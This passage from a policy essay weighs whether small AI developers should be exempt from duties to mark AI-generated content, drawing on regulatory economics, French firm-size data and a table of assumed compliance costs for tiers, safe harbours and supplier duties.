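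The legal scholar Richard Pierce objects that small firms cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulators try to prevent. Bradford answers that some exemption still makes sense, because the benefit of regulating a firm approaches zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost does not. Bradford is right, but the exempt group may be tiny. Suppose the benefit, after subtracting variable costs, is still $400,000 at one million users but grows with the square root of the number of users. The break-even size then falls from 5,000 users to 25. This pattern seems more realistic for fake recordings, since a single user can do a lot of damage.

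Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, observes that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. This is a good argument for covering small providers, since fraudsters might otherwise seek them out, but it is weaker if fraudsters can just as easily run an open-weight model at home with the marking step deleted.

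### A signal that keeps its meaning

In the label experiments, people tended to trust unlabelled content more when other items had labels, which favours wide coverage. But cookie notices show that people can stop reading what they see everywhere.

The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) distinguishes two reasons disclosures fail. One is overload, when a single disclosure contains too much information. The other is accumulation, when people face too many separate disclosures. Shortening each notice helps with overload but does little about accumulation.

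Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *The Futility of Cost Benefit Analysis in Financial Disclosure Regulation*, explain why lawmakers overlook the accumulation of disclosures. Each new disclosure reduces the attention people can give to all the others, including those required by other agencies and in other fields. No lawmaker bears that loss, and lawmakers have no way to coordinate. They find this failure even in mortgage disclosure rules that an American consumer agency had rigorously analysed for cost-effectiveness.

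Each AI notice takes little time to read, but the time adds up. A person who sees 40 notices a day and spends five seconds on each would spend about 20 hours a year reading them. Most people would stop reading instead, and would miss the few notices that mattered.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon mandatory disclosure, or at least presume against it. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb replies that this replaces one dogma with another, and that researchers should test which disclosures work. Bubb's approach suits AI duties better because the duties differ so much. For example, a million more files with hidden marks do far less harm than a million more pop-up notices.

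The costs of cheap duties also add up. A developer with 25 duties that cost $400 each pays $10,000, even if no legislature imposed more than one of them. Chambers and McLaughlin, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that growth in an industry's regulation was associated with a fall in its number of small firms, but not significantly with its number of large ones. The link was stronger when regulation had already grown rapidly in earlier years. This correlation is what one would expect if fixed costs were adding up, but it does not prove that the rules drove the small firms out.

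Bradford warns that adding up the cost of every rule can exaggerate the total, since one training session may cover two laws. The benefits overlap too. Cleaner fuel does less good at a factory that already filters its smoke, and a visible label probably adds less to an image that already has a hidden mark. Legislators should therefore count only what a new duty adds to the costs and benefits of existing ones.

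### Enforcement across 100,000 developers

Suppose a regulator can examine 200 of the 100,000 small developers each year, so each has a 0.2% chance of being examined. A developer who cared only about money would spend $2,000 on compliance only if the penalty exceeded $1 million. A penalty that large would frighten honest developers and raise their legal exposure until the duty was no longer cheap. Legislators may therefore have to choose between a duty that is cheap for small parties and one that deters dishonest ones.

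Many people obey laws without calculating their chances of being caught, but those who do harm are probably less likely to obey. If 80% of all small developers complied, but only 20% of those whose systems would otherwise cause harm, the country would spend $160 million to get a fifth of the possible benefit.

Officials can, however, enforce the duty without inspecting everyone, by acting on complaints or asking large platforms which tools produce the unmarked files they receive. A universal duty also simplifies each case, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove how many users a provider had. Officials could give small developers time to fix a first violation, as Colorado does for automated decisions, and save heavy penalties for people who remove marks on purpose. That would do more to keep the duty's cost low than a small reduction in engineering costs.

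### What a threshold costs

The choice also depends on the drawbacks of having a threshold, and Bradford lists several. Legislators have to draft the exemption, officials have to police it, and firms have to find out whether they qualify. Customers and business partners may need to know which firms are exempt, and some firms will change their behaviour to stay exempt.

These costs provide the best theoretical support for the argument from low cost. In Bradford's model, exempting a party saves its compliance cost but loses the benefit of covering it, so the net saving can never exceed the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is $20 and a developer spends $30 worth of time counting users to see whether it is exempt, the exemption wastes money even for the smallest developer. If the fixed cost is $2,000, the $30 hardly matters. The argument therefore requires compliance to be cheap compared with the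 cost of running an exemption. Becker compared the cost of marking with the cost of developing a model, which does not show that marking is cheap in this sense.

The best-known evidence on how firms avoid thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm's duties at that size include setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and sending the government monthly details of its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms drops sharply from 49 employees to 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for a second year, compared with 4% at 47 employees and 2% at 52.

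The researchers inferred from the shape of this distribution that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The total cost started at about a fifth of one average salary for a firm with 50 employees and rose with each further worker. They estimated that the economy lost 3.4% of GDP because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not fall enough to prevent unemployment. The loss would have been 1.3% if wages had been fully flexible. Small firms gained from the rules, while workers lost most. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights, reports that some firms split into smaller companies.

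These figures combine the cost of the duties with the cost of the threshold, so they do not show that France would gain by applying the same duties to every firm. A threshold for a cheap duty would also distort behaviour less. A provider approaching one million users would be very unlikely to turn customers away to avoid spending $2,000 on marking. The French evidence therefore counts more against thresholds for expensive duties, such as annual audits, than against exempting hobbyists from cheap ones.

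Economists who have studied the choice generally think lighter rules for small firms are sometimes justified. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) showed that when compliance is proportionally cheaper for large firms, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off. In *Regulation and small business*, a literature survey published by the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska agree that tiers can raise the net benefit to society but warn that they can also discourage small firms from growing.

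### Between a threshold and a universal duty

Legislators have several ways to cover small developers without imposing the full cost on them at once. The table below applies five of them to the same 100,000 small developers. All the figures are assumptions.

| Option | What changes for small developers | Total cost | Break-even benefit per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty at once | Nothing; each spends $2,000 | $200 million | $2,000 |
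| Safe harbour | An approved method protects them from penalties, which saves $500 each in legal costs | $150 million | $1,500 |
| Phase-in | They start two years later, when the work costs half as much | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Tiers | They owe only the simplest part of the duty, at $300 each | $30 million | $300 |
| Free shared tool | The state spends $3 million on a tool, and each developer spends $200 to use it | $23 million | $230 |
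| Duty on model suppliers | 50 suppliers spend $100,000 each to build the feature in, and each small developer spends $20 to check it | $7 million | $70 |

The options differ in benefits as well as cost, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best. A phase-in loses two years of benefits, and a tier may leave out the part of the duty that does the most good.

Tiers work best when a duty has separable parts. Bradford imagines a building law that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings, alarms and signs in medium-sized ones, and only signs in the smallest. SB 53 similarly divides its duties between frontier developers. Marking is harder to divide, but a legislature could require metadata from everyone and durable watermarks only from large providers. Each extra tier gives firms another threshold to check and perhaps avoid crossing.

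**Phase-in periods** help if compliance is getting cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites the Clean Power Plan, an American rule on power stations that turned out to cost much less than officials first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. Marking software may also become cheaper, but a delay does not reduce the time needed to interpret a vague statute.

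**Safe harbours** reduce legal exposure, which cheap software cannot do by itself. The same paper suggests that a law could treat proper use of an approved tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits. Firms that fed the tool misleading information would lose the protection. However, everyone might adopt the approved tool and keep using it after somebody has learned to defeat it.

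**Shared tools** give small firms some advantages of size. Bradford notes that small American employers can buy standardised pension plans, whose designers spread the cost of complying with pension law over many clients. In another of Bradford's examples, five small firms would each spend 100 to comply with a rule that brings each a benefit of 90, a combined loss of 50. If they merged at a cost of 50, the new firm would spend 350 on compliance for a benefit of 450, a net gain of 50 after the merger cost. Developers who share a marking tool could save in the same way without merging, but somebody has to maintain the tool, and a fault in it would affect everyone who relied on it.

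**Duties on suppliers** are useful because thousands of small image generators may depend on a few original models. Each supplier knows how its model works and can build in marking once for everyone. These duties do not help with models that people have already downloaded, or with duties that depend on local facts, such as whether an advertisement misleads customers. The law would still need a rule against knowingly removing the marking step, which could reasonably apply to everyone because leaving a working mark in place costs almost nothing.
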